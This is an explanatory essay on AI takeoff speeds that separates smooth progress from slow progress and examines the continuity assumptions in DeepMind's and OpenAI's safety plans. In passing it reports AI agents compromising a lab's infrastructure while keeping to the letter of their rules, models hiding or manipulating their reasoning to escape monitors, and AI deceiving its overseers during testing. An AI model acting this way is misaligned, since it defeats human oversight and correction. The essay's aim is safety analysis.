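# Smooth AI Progress and the Time Needed to Oversee It

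## Why smooth progress is not the same as slow progress

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is smooth if capabilities rise without sudden jumps, and slow if they take a long time to rise. Writers on AI safety have often confused the two. Many plans for building advanced AI depend on developers having time to study each new system and fix its faults before a much stronger one exists. Smooth progress does not guarantee that time, though it may seem to, because capabilities can rise without jumps and still rise too fast for the people checking them to keep up.

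Suppose that a score of AI ability doubles in eight months, doubles again in four, then in two, then in one. The score grows sixteenfold over those fifteen months without a sudden jump, and even in the last month it rises by little more than 2 percent a day. Now suppose that a safety team needs six months to study a new system properly. If the team starts at the beginning of the period, the score grows by about 70 percent during the study. If it starts six months before the end, the score grows almost sevenfold. If it starts at the end and the score keeps doubling every month, then by the time the team finishes, the newest models score 64 times as high as the system it studied.

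### The terms

A capability metric is a number that tracks what AI systems can do. One well-known example is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR rates tasks, mostly in software engineering, by how long a skilled human needs to complete them, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gives rounded figures: about 30 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the first months of 2026.

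The rate of progress is how much a metric grows in a given time, and it can be conveniently stated as a doubling time. Clark's figures grow eightfold, then tenfold, then ninefold in successive years. That is very fast, but the factor hardly changes, so these few round numbers alone give no sign that the doubling time is shrinking. Any exponential curve bends upwards on ordinary graph paper even though its doubling time is fixed, and a team that reviews progress every six months will see the metric grow by the same multiple between reviews. A curve is steepening, in the sense used here, if its doubling time shrinks, so that the metric grows by a larger multiple in each six-month period.

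*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological change, defines a jump, or discontinuity, as occurring when an advance pushes a metric "substantially above what would be expected based on extrapolating past progress". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work humans can.) Most later writers borrow this definition. The group measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For example, chess software gained a bit over five years of progress at once in 2007.

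The fifteen-month example contains no such advance. Yet an observer who extended the trend from the first eight months would have forecast less than fourfold growth by month fifteen, when actual growth was sixteenfold. The difference equals seventeen months of progress at the old pace. It grew a little every week, and nobody could have attributed it to a particular invention. AI Impacts acknowledged this problem with its own definition of a discontinuity. If AI improves AI, the group wrote, each step is only a little faster than the last, so the process is not strictly a discontinuity, but with quick enough growth it would be "much like a discontinuity from our perspective".

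Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the engineering and research that produce better AI systems, is the main reason to expect the curve of AI progress to steepen. Researchers hand some of their work to existing models and so finish the next generation sooner, and that generation can take over more of the work. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI futures, traces this loop back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of machines that design better machines. In July 2026 senior staff of the major Western AI companies signed a statement, which Clark reprinted, saying that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

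An iterative safety plan finds and fixes safety problems one generation of models at a time, rather than solving them all in advance. Such plans need some form of continuity in AI progress, and a few, including Google DeepMind's, list it as an assumption.

### How "slow" came to stand for "smooth"

The vocabulary comes from a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about the speed of AI "takeoff", the passage from modest to overwhelming influence. Yudkowsky thought it might take anything from hours to a few years. Readers labelled Hanson's view "slow", which was a poor description even then. As Matthew Barnett points out in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Hanson objected to the idea that one project would race ahead of everyone else. He thought machine intelligence could make the whole economy double within months.

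In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines takeoff speed by calendar time, so "slow" has its everyday meaning. He measures the time from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, then used the word differently. In 2018 he defined slow takeoff as a future with "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before output first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. Any other future is a fast takeoff. Christiano's horizontal axis is also calendar time, but his vertical axis is the size of the world economy, and his test is the order in which growth rates appear. He wanted to know whether moderately powerful AI would change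 the world before extremely powerful AI arrived, which is a separate question from how soon either would arrive.

World output now doubles about every 24 years. An economy that doubled in four years and then in one would be changing faster than anyone has experienced, yet it would count as slow under Christiano's definition. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, interpreted the definition as a claim about the ratio between one doubling time and the next. He called ratios of four or more fast and ratios of two or less slow. The six-month review example has a ratio of two at every step, so it would be a slow takeoff if its months were years and its score were world output.

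AI Impacts applied the same test to history, searching for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The group found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, but it transformed the world even though growth sped up without a jump. By Davidson's estimate, the doubling time of world output fell from 223 years in the period up to 1820 to 33 years in the period up to 1913.

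Readers took "slow" in its ordinary sense even after it had acquired this technical one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano on Astral Codex Ten, describes slow takeoff as a gradual exponential curve and concludes that there will be time to prepare, to test AIs slightly below human level and to bring governments on board. The definition does imply that weaker systems will come first and that people will notice them. But how many months people get with those systems depends on the doubling times, which the word "gradual" does not specify.

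### Pulling the two apart

Barnett had already tried to prevent this confusion in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), where he proposed replacing "slow" with "continuous". He defined continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops along a path "roughly in line with what we would have expected by extrapolating from past progress". This definition again tracks progress over calendar time, but it concerns departures from the trend, however steep the trend is. He first clarified that continuous does not necessarily mean slow, using the example of generative adversarial networks, an early method for producing images. In 2014 they made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they made nearly photographic ones in colour. Each paper improved a little on the last and used somewhat more computing power, and no project made a sudden large advance.

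In his 2020 catalogue, Barnett acknowledged a weakness in this definition. Whether a path follows from past progress depends on which period the forecaster extrapolates, so the same steepening curve can pass or fail the test. Someone in 1800 who extrapolated the previous century's growth would have missed the industrial era. Barnett also reported that some readers preferred the terms "gradual" or "incremental", because a mathematically continuous function can be arbitrarily steep.

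Barnett thought clock time mattered less than whether single projects would break the trend. If capabilities might leap, he argued, developers have to get a system's values right the first time, because an AI could behave well in testing and pursue other aims once it is safe from correction. If capabilities rise continuously, each system is only slightly more capable than its predecessors, including the ones that help to monitor it, and developers can deal with misbehaving systems as they turn up. This is the simplest form of the case for iterative safety plans. It is reasonable, but it concerns the size of the step from one system to the next and doesn't address how long people have between steps. A developer who releases a slightly better model every few weeks can take many small steps before anyone has finished examining the first.

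Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) states that takeoff could last less than a year without any discontinuity. It reaches this conclusion by measuring progress against both effective compute and calendar time. Capability rises continuously with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson measured takeoff in calendar time, as the number of years from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

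Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the first. He expected effective compute to rise more than fivefold a year during this stretch, and thought a hundredfold possible. The 10,000-fold increase would take nearly six years at the fivefold rate and two years at the hundredfold rate, even though capability rises with compute along the same curve in both cases. The gap could also be much smaller. One analogy he considered, based on human brains being only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, suggests a tenfold gap, which would take six months at the hundredfold rate. In his simulations, AI's own contribution to research also cut the time by a factor of about 2.5.

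Assuming no discontinuity, Davidson estimated about a 15 percent chance that takeoff would take less than a year and about a 60 percent chance that it would take less than five. He also gave reasons it might take longer. AI's particular strengths might let it do a fifth of human tasks, but the rest might be far harder to automate, and chip production might not keep up. He called his probabilities unstable, and they are now more than three years old, but the distinction between smooth and slow progress does not depend on them.

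Two blog posts that year made the same point. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, on Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's blog Planned Obsolescence, argued that a company whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times over. If those AIs did AI research, they might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Alexander reviewed Davidson's work in an Astral Codex Ten post, which he offered as penance for having used the phrase "slow takeoff" himself. He compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is at nearly the same height as the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to want to ski down.

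Slowness and continuity also have different benefits. The 2023 post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* distinguishes them in its reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy. Slowness gives society time to respond and coordinate. Continuity keeps capabilities from leaping past existing safeguards, and makes it more likely that researchers can use one generation of models to align the next, such as GPT-5 to align GPT-6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written only of "slow" takeoff, which he said would give "more time to figure out empirically how to solve the safety problem". The post's reading that he also meant continuous takeoff is a guess.

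By 2024 some people were tired of the word "slow". On LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, a writer called Raemon published *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. The post argues that early AI systems help to build later ones in a smooth takeoff, so a given level of capability may well arrive sooner than it would if AI contributed little to research until a late breakthrough. Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", and worried that policymakers who heard "slow" would assume they had years to prepare. That worry was reasonable, since an AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA describes slow takeoff as gradual improvement "over months or years", which is the span Bostrom had called moderate.

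The horizontal axis can also measure something other than calendar time or compute. Tobias Baumann, whose proposal is in Barnett's catalogue, suggested tracking the share of economic activity that autonomous AI performs. He allowed time to be measured as "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of growth, or "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. Barnett also noted the objection that the work required to align the systems is a better measure than the clock time Bostrom used, though harder to take. Under that measure, a team that needs six months to study each model would count progress per review instead of per month.

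## Finding out which kind of continuity a plan assumes

Safety plans that assume continuous AI progress differ in what they compare capability with. Continuity in inputs means that capability rises without jumps as computing power, data and research effort increase, however fast those inputs grow. Continuity in calendar time means that capability rises without jumps from one month to the next. Continuity relative to oversight means that capability grows by no more than the safety margin during one oversight cycle. An oversight cycle is the time it takes to study a new system, evaluate it, correct what was wrong and check the correction. The safety margin is the amount of further growth in capability over which developers expect their existing safeguards to keep working.

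Plans often don't name the horizontal axis, but an imagined case can help identify it. Suppose a company's research effort, most of it supplied by AI, grows a hundredfold in a month. Capability rises smoothly with that effort, while the safety team is still writing up its tests of last month's model. People who would say their assumption still holds are assuming continuity in inputs. Those who would call this a break in the trend are assuming continuity in calendar time. Those who would first ask whether the safety team had finished are assuming continuity relative to oversight.

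### Google DeepMind: continuity in inputs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's technical agenda for preventing severe harm from AGI and specifies which kind of continuity it assumes. Two of its five assumptions concern how AI will progress. One is that AI could plausibly automate research and so begin a period of accelerating growth. The other is "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities will scale "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Shah and colleagues add that they do not assume progress will be smooth over calendar time.

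A growth model from economics shows why they leave calendar time out. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into improving it. The model's equation is

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

where θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power c, then the effort is proportional to A, so I = cA. Substituting this gives

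dA/dt = k A^γ, with γ = λ − β + 1

where k is another constant. If λ is larger than β, then γ is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic, which means that each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant factor. With γ = 2 the factor is a half, as in the fifteen-month example.

A has no sudden jumps in this equation. It is a straight line when plotted against research effort, because effort is a multiple of A, but when plotted against the date it would become infinite at a finite time if λ exceeded β and no physical limit intervened. Nobody knows whether λ exceeds β. Shah and colleagues cite 2024 estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which put the ratio of λ to β at 0.83 for computer chess, the field with the best data, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model is also crude, because it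 ignores the computing power that experiments need, which makes growth look too fast, and holds the total stock of computing power fixed, which makes growth look too slow. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for.

Their plan relies on continuity in inputs in two ways. First, it lets researchers test their methods on current systems and find mistaken assumptions as capabilities rise. Second, it lets them prepare for the capabilities that could appear over the "next several scales" and leave much stronger systems for later. If hacking ability is rising with scale, for example, the company can improve its detection of misuse before it trains the model that makes this necessary. If progress were less predictable, the company would need wider safety margins, and past some point guarding against every possible leap would be impractical.

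The assumption allows some surprises, provided they are "not too large", "not too frequent" and "not too general". A surprise is too large if a model goes in a single step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Reliability matters because the harms that concern Shah and colleagues mostly require complex plans, which an unreliable model would probably get wrong somewhere. Surprises are too frequent if the company can no longer deal with them at reasonable expense. A surprise is too general if it improves abilities across the board. A sudden gain in one narrow skill is less worrying because the model's other weaknesses will probably still limit it in real tasks.

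Calendar time matters again when a plan assumes a limit on how often surprises occur. Suppose there is one unwelcome surprise for every tenfold rise in effective compute. Davidson considered two growth rates. If effective compute grew fivefold a year, the company would face a surprise about every seventeen months, and if it grew a hundredfold a year, every six months. At the faster rate, the people who deal with the surprises would have about a third as much time for each one, even though the number of surprises per tenfold rise in compute is the same.

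In a footnote, Shah and colleagues write that "sufficiently drastic acceleration" would have similar implications to a jump and so would count as one, but they restrict this to acceleration relative to computation, research effort and data. Suppose that inputs double every year and that each doubling has been raising a capability score by 40 percent. If the next doubling raises the score tenfold, the footnote applies and the assumption has failed. If inputs start to double every week and each doubling still raises the score by 40 percent, the footnote does not apply. But the score will then rise more than 6,000-fold in six months, and a team with a six-month testing schedule would surely find that harder to handle than the tenfold rise.

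Shah and colleagues accept this consequence. Once AI can do machine-learning research at expert level, they see a significant chance of a large jump "with respect to time". They think their assumption would still hold, because the jump would come from a surge in one of the inputs, automated research effort. This makes the assumption rather easy to satisfy, because stronger AI supplies more research effort, and capability can hardly get ahead of an input that grows along with it. A new training method that made models far more capable for the same computing power and research effort would still violate the assumption, and could catch a developer unprepared between one model and the next. But the assumption does not limit how much can change while a safety team is at work.

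DeepMind's plan also assumes that safety research will speed up alongside AI progress. Shah and colleagues expect to foresee the risks they now defer "as long as we accelerate safety and security research in parallel". They argue that if AI does much of the safety work, a break in the trend over calendar time would look closer to normal when plotted against the cognitive labour spent preparing for it. The plan therefore states that progress is continuous in inputs, but it also depends on progress being continuous relative to the amount of oversight. Whether AI labour can speed up safety research enough is a separate question.

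### What happens when milestones arrive every three days

In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, a July 2025 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan interviewed Albanie, a co-author of the paper who had contributed mainly to the section on assumptions. Filan said he had misunderstood the continuity assumption when he first read it. He pointed out that an experiment takes time to run, and that somebody then has to think about the result and build a fix. As long as humans do this work, it takes calendar time. He was confused about how an iterative approach could work in practice if capabilities were not continuous in calendar time.

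Albanie replied that reassessment of risk "needs to happen at shortening time scales", guided by careful measurement of how much research the models can do. Filan asked how that would work when capabilities were growing extremely fast. Albanie described a horizon some distance ahead of current systems, over which the company believes it can carry out the necessary tests and mitigations. As progress speeds up, the checks become more frequent. If the intervals became too short for the company to continue safely, "the system would have to stop".

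Filan then gave a more concrete example, in which current safeguards will work for the next doubling of research input and the team starts on new ones once input has grown by a factor of 1.3. Albanie agreed with this description. Growth by a factor of 1.3 takes about 38 percent of a doubling time, which leaves 62 percent for finding the new safeguards. That is about seven and a half months if research input doubles every year, and nineteen days if it doubles every month. Filan himself imagined milestones arriving every three days, which DeepMind's staff might conceivably manage, and then every day and a half, which would be too fast even for them. Would AI researchers then have to do much of the safety work?

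Albanie said yes, when things are moving quickly, and called this "a fairly foundational component". He also thought the difficulty of arranging it was one of the most likely reasons a risk assessment would lead to a halt. Progress would stop if the company could not become confident enough in the arrangement.

This answer is coherent, but it changes the kind of claim the plan makes. Continuity in inputs is a forecast that researchers can test against data. Albanie describes continuity relative to oversight as something the developer brings about by stopping whenever capability is about to outgrow the checks, so its value depends on whether the developer would really stop. He said that stopping was not a "foundational axiom" of the plan and would follow only if no adequate mitigation was available in time. He also thought it "highly plausible" that an inability to make a strong safety case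 would hold progress back. Someone who reads only the continuity assumption could easily miss how much the plan's safety in a fast period depends on the developer's willingness to stop.

Filan compared the plan with "The Checklist", a blog post by Sam Bowman of Anthropic. He considered the post influential but did not think it was Anthropic's official plan. He summarised it as being about automating AI research, particularly safety research. Shah and colleagues say that such automation is not the main aim of their approach. Albanie explained that DeepMind's projects are more varied but would concentrate on automated safety research if AI development accelerated sharply. The two approaches would then have much the same horizontal axis. Both would need safety work to grow as fast as capability, but would not need progress to be slow.

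### OpenAI: from one system to the next

OpenAI's statements are harder to read because the axis changes between statements and sometimes within a single page. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early one, says a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. Its reasons concern calendar time, because a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. The same passage predicts that powerful AI will make the world progress much faster. Both claims can be true, but faster progress reduces the time that a gradual transition is supposed to provide.

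OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the company's reasoning most clearly. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when systems that solved toy problems would turn into ones that changed the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point in "a series of systems of increasing usefulness". The company argues that if progress is discontinuous, developers can only practise for the moment AGI arrives, by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants, as OpenAI did when it at first held back the language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI therefore practises iterative deployment, releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them.

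Here the horizontal axis is the sequence of systems, which does not determine how much time passes between them. OpenAI also writes that models have grown in usefulness "steadily over the years", which is a claim about past progress in calendar time. It expects the transformative effects of AGI to begin within a few years and thinks the eventual world will probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s. On this page, OpenAI presents small steps between systems as a reason to think that deployment aids safety, but it does not promise slow progress or say how long each system must be in use before anyone has learned enough from it.

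Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the page when it appeared. He thought it made the company more inclined to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025). His worry is fair for any plan that treats continuity as a reason to deploy. Evidence of danger takes time to collect, and if the people collecting it bear the burden of proof, they will raise fewer objections when there is less time between systems.

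OpenAI's later statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, describes two schools of thought about AI. In one, AI is like the printing press or the internet and develops in ways that give society a chance to adapt. The other concerns superintelligence. Time to adapt is therefore part of one possible future, and gradual progress does not show which future is coming. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, comes closer to treating that time as a requirement. He writes that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, understand it and integrate it, and that this "requires time". He foresees periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to make sure that serious problems have been solved before it goes further. He also expects AI's emergent behaviours to become increasingly hard to predict, whereas DeepMind's plan relies on capabilities scaling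 predictably.

Two statements that OpenAI published on 6 September 2026 discuss the pace of AI progress in terms of oversight. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expects the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps" at least as large as those since 2023. By "jumps" he seems to mean large gains over several years, which need not break any trend. He also expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development, and he wants confidence in safety to limit how far developers scale them. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

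In the other statement, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI writes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" and says it will slow or stop development if it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system. Like Albanie, OpenAI treats continuity relative to oversight as something a developer may have to enforce. Its older argument, that developers can learn from each system because systems improve gradually, doesn't include this condition.

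### From small steps to "we can correct as we go"

All these plans draw on an inference from gradual progress to correctable mistakes. Spelled out, it needs four premises.

1. Each new system is only slightly more capable than its predecessor.
2. Developers finish an oversight cycle on one system before they take the next step.
3. When a system fails, somebody notices, and the damage is small enough to recover from.
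4. What developers learn from one system also holds for the next.

If all four are true, developers can correct problems as they go. Continuity in inputs meets most of the first condition, but it guarantees small steps only if developers also raise the inputs gradually. A company that trains its next model with a hundred times the computing power can make a very large jump in capability, even if capability rises smoothly with computing power. Shah and colleagues address this by assuming "relatively gradual increases in the inputs". They also mention an exception whose timing a developer cannot control. Someone outside the company may discover a better way to use a model already on the market, suddenly giving its users capabilities that no one has tested for safety.

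Continuity in inputs does not establish whether the second premise holds, for the reason Filan gave. Continuity in calendar time helps but is not enough, as the fifteen-month example shows. Only continuity relative to oversight is enough, because its definition includes the length of the oversight cycle.

The third and fourth premises can fail at any speed of progress. A technology that develops slowly can do harm that nobody notices, and a system only slightly stronger than the last can be the first strong enough to cause a disaster. Small steps make the fourth premise somewhat more likely to hold, since two systems of similar ability are more likely to have similar faults. But OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

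### Failures that nobody sees

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against the third premise. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth grants that if this works for AI, humanity will probably survive, and concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. He names two well-known cases, a sudden leap in capabilities and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its overseers, but most of the post is about failures that require neither.

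In his first example, a software executive pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the programs fail silently and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's behaviour and developers train it to earn better judgements, works the same way. The training fixes some problems, but it also favours mistakes that people tend to overlook. This can happen with weak models too, and each round of training may make the remaining faults harder to see.

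People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works, but the user never thinks to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Asking a second AI for advice may not help. For example, suppose a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder watches an enemy prepare some. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little to judge who is right. This example counts against any plan in which AI does the checking and humans only arbitrate.

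His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but caused harm that laboratory tests could not reveal and that took decades of large-scale use to appear. An oversight cycle long enough to catch the problem would have lasted decades. Car technology was not improving explosively in those years, but the cycle was too long for the pace at which people adopted leaded petrol, so the second premise failed along with the third.

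Wentworth's last objection, which he takes from Christiano, is that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A campaigner can find out by experiment which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much harder to find out that way whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Developers who keep correcting their systems against measurable stand-ins for what they want may improve performance on those measures and lose track of the rest of what they want.

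These examples show that iteration can fail without a jump, but not how often it will. Feedback can also be partial, and researchers can sometimes redesign a process so that more of its faults are visible. OpenAI tried this with models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Pachocki explains that the company trains these models on their results and tries not to train them on how their reasoning looks, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Wentworth's executive should have done roughly the same with the error messages. By September 2026, however, Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. The models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they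 can do more without writing any of it down. If greater capability makes failures harder to see, the third premise becomes harder to satisfy with each generation, even if each step is small.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's objection concerns recovery and the transfer of lessons. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that humanity must align a dangerously powerful AI on the "first critical try", because failure would leave nobody to try again. His complaint is that simple, robust methods usually take a long time to find, not that the problem is unsolvable in principle. For decades, most neural networks used sigmoids, which are complicated and fragile, until researchers discovered that a much simpler component worked far better. He expects the developers of the first dangerous AI to have to make do with the equivalent of sigmoids.

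Yudkowsky restated the argument in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He writes that any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on AIs that could not. But a capable AI can work out which situation it is in, so its good behavior when it can't kill everyone doesn't show that it can be trusted when it can.

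Yudkowsky thinks continuity doesn't solve this, and his example is the German invasion of France in 1940. The French had built the Maginot Line of forts along much of their border. They expected an army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans came through faster. An invasion is continuous, since one battalion crosses the border and then another, but the French could not study the first battalion, learn what was wrong with their defences and rebuild them before the second arrived. Some readers disputed Yudkowsky's account of the line's purpose, but they generally thought his argument still held.

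Another of his examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982 engineers sent it a software update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one that would have fixed the mistake. A developer who counts on correcting an AI later faces the same risk if the AI's fault affects the developer's ability to correct it.

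One commenter on *Irretrievability* suggested treating all this as a problem in control theory. A system drifts off course while a controller corrects it, and trouble begins when the drift is faster than the correction. Viking's correction rate fell to zero when it lost contact. The French misjudged both rates, expecting the Germans to be slower and themselves to be quicker. This is close to continuity relative to oversight, and more useful than "one shot" because developers can try to estimate both rates before anything goes wrong.

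*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, applies the objection to iterative deployment. MIRI argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. OpenAI instead concludes from the same uncertainty that developers have to learn by building and releasing systems. Both conclusions depend on how much people can learn from systems that are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

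In a 2022 reply that another commenter on *Irretrievability* quotes, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of blurring two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected experiments to give "a lot of feedback about what works". Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, added that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond. Marks's argument depends on continuity. If the ability to deceive grows gradually, there should be a period of clumsy attempts that people can catch.

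Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) makes a similar case. Developers might catch an AI trying to take over and learn from that. People sometimes get hard technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough to learn from. Carlsmith recognises that the worry about AI is that no practice conditions will be similar enough. Gradual progress may also give developers better tools, since they can use weaker systems to help align stronger ones.

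An incident at OpenAI gives some support to each side. In July 2026 the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in an episode that also involved the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. The failure was visible and survivable, and it led to corrections, much as Christiano and Marks would hope. But Pachocki reports that the agents had obeyed a rule against manipulating people while taking other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Their training had carried over only in part, and Yudkowsky expects that kind of failure to be fatal in a much stronger system.

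Yudkowsky denies ever dismissing experiments. *AGI Ruin* says that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and the 2026 post repeats that space engineers learned from earlier probes and still lost later ones. Several commenters on *Irretrievability* concluded that the real disagreement is about whether people will learn enough, which is a matter of degree that historical analogies cannot settle. Marks, replying to the same post, thinks that each level of capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker AIs can lower it substantially. He says that how well this works depends on how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones, how well people use the opportunity, and how much time they have with the weaker systems before the stronger ones arrive. Continuity in inputs makes similarity more likely, but a shrinking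 doubling time leaves less time to prepare.

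## Checking the capability curve for jumps

To check a forecast of continuity, a tester chooses a capability metric and what to plot it against, fits the trend up to some date, and measures how far later models depart from that trend. Each of these choices can create or hide a jump.

### Setting up the test

A single benchmark makes a poor metric because it covers a narrow range of difficulty. Weak models all score near zero, strong ones all score near 100 percent, and scores climb steeply in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b is

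score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. They estimated all these quantities together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that pace, scores on a benchmark with α = 8 would go from 10 to 90 percent in one year. Someone watching only that benchmark might report a leap, although capability had risen in a straight line.

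The research group Epoch AI maintains a running version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

The horizontal axis should match the plan's claim. Plotting capability against dates tests continuity in calendar time, while plotting it against training compute comes closer to testing continuity in inputs. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to capability against the logarithm of training compute within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

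Effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, is closer to what DeepMind means in its plan, but using it can make the test circular. Ho and colleagues infer algorithmic progress from the capability that training compute doesn't explain. If a model's capability jumped for no known reason, this method would count the jump as algorithmic progress, and the curve of capability against effective compute would still look smooth. A fair test needs a measure of research effort that doesn't come from the models' scores, such as the number of researchers or the compute they use for experiments.

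Researchers commonly express a surprise either in years of earlier progress or as a forecast error. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* uses years, and calls a gain of 10 to 100 years at once a moderate discontinuity and anything bigger a large one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses forecast error. It fitted eight candidate curves to the earliest data, predicted the scores of the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the exercise. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over six months.

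Ho and colleagues ran a simpler forecast by extending the trend from the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They chose that date because it was about the least favourable one available. The forecast was still only slightly below what the best models achieved over the next year.

### Ten steps and one score

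All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of success is the same at each step and independent of the other steps. Its chance of completing the task is then the per-step success rate raised to the tenth power.

| Success per step | Ten-step task | Hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | about 0% |
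| 80% | 11% | about 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

As per-step success rises smoothly from 70 to 95 percent, success on the ten-step task rises from about 3 percent to about 60. The task scores at 70 and 75 percent per step are 3 and 6 percent, so a tester who drew a straight line through them would forecast 17 percent at 95 percent per step, which is 43 points too low. The tester could have forecast the score correctly by tracking per-step success and knowing that the task had ten steps. The hundred-step task shows almost no progress over the same range, then becomes feasible as per-step success rises another four points, to 99 percent.

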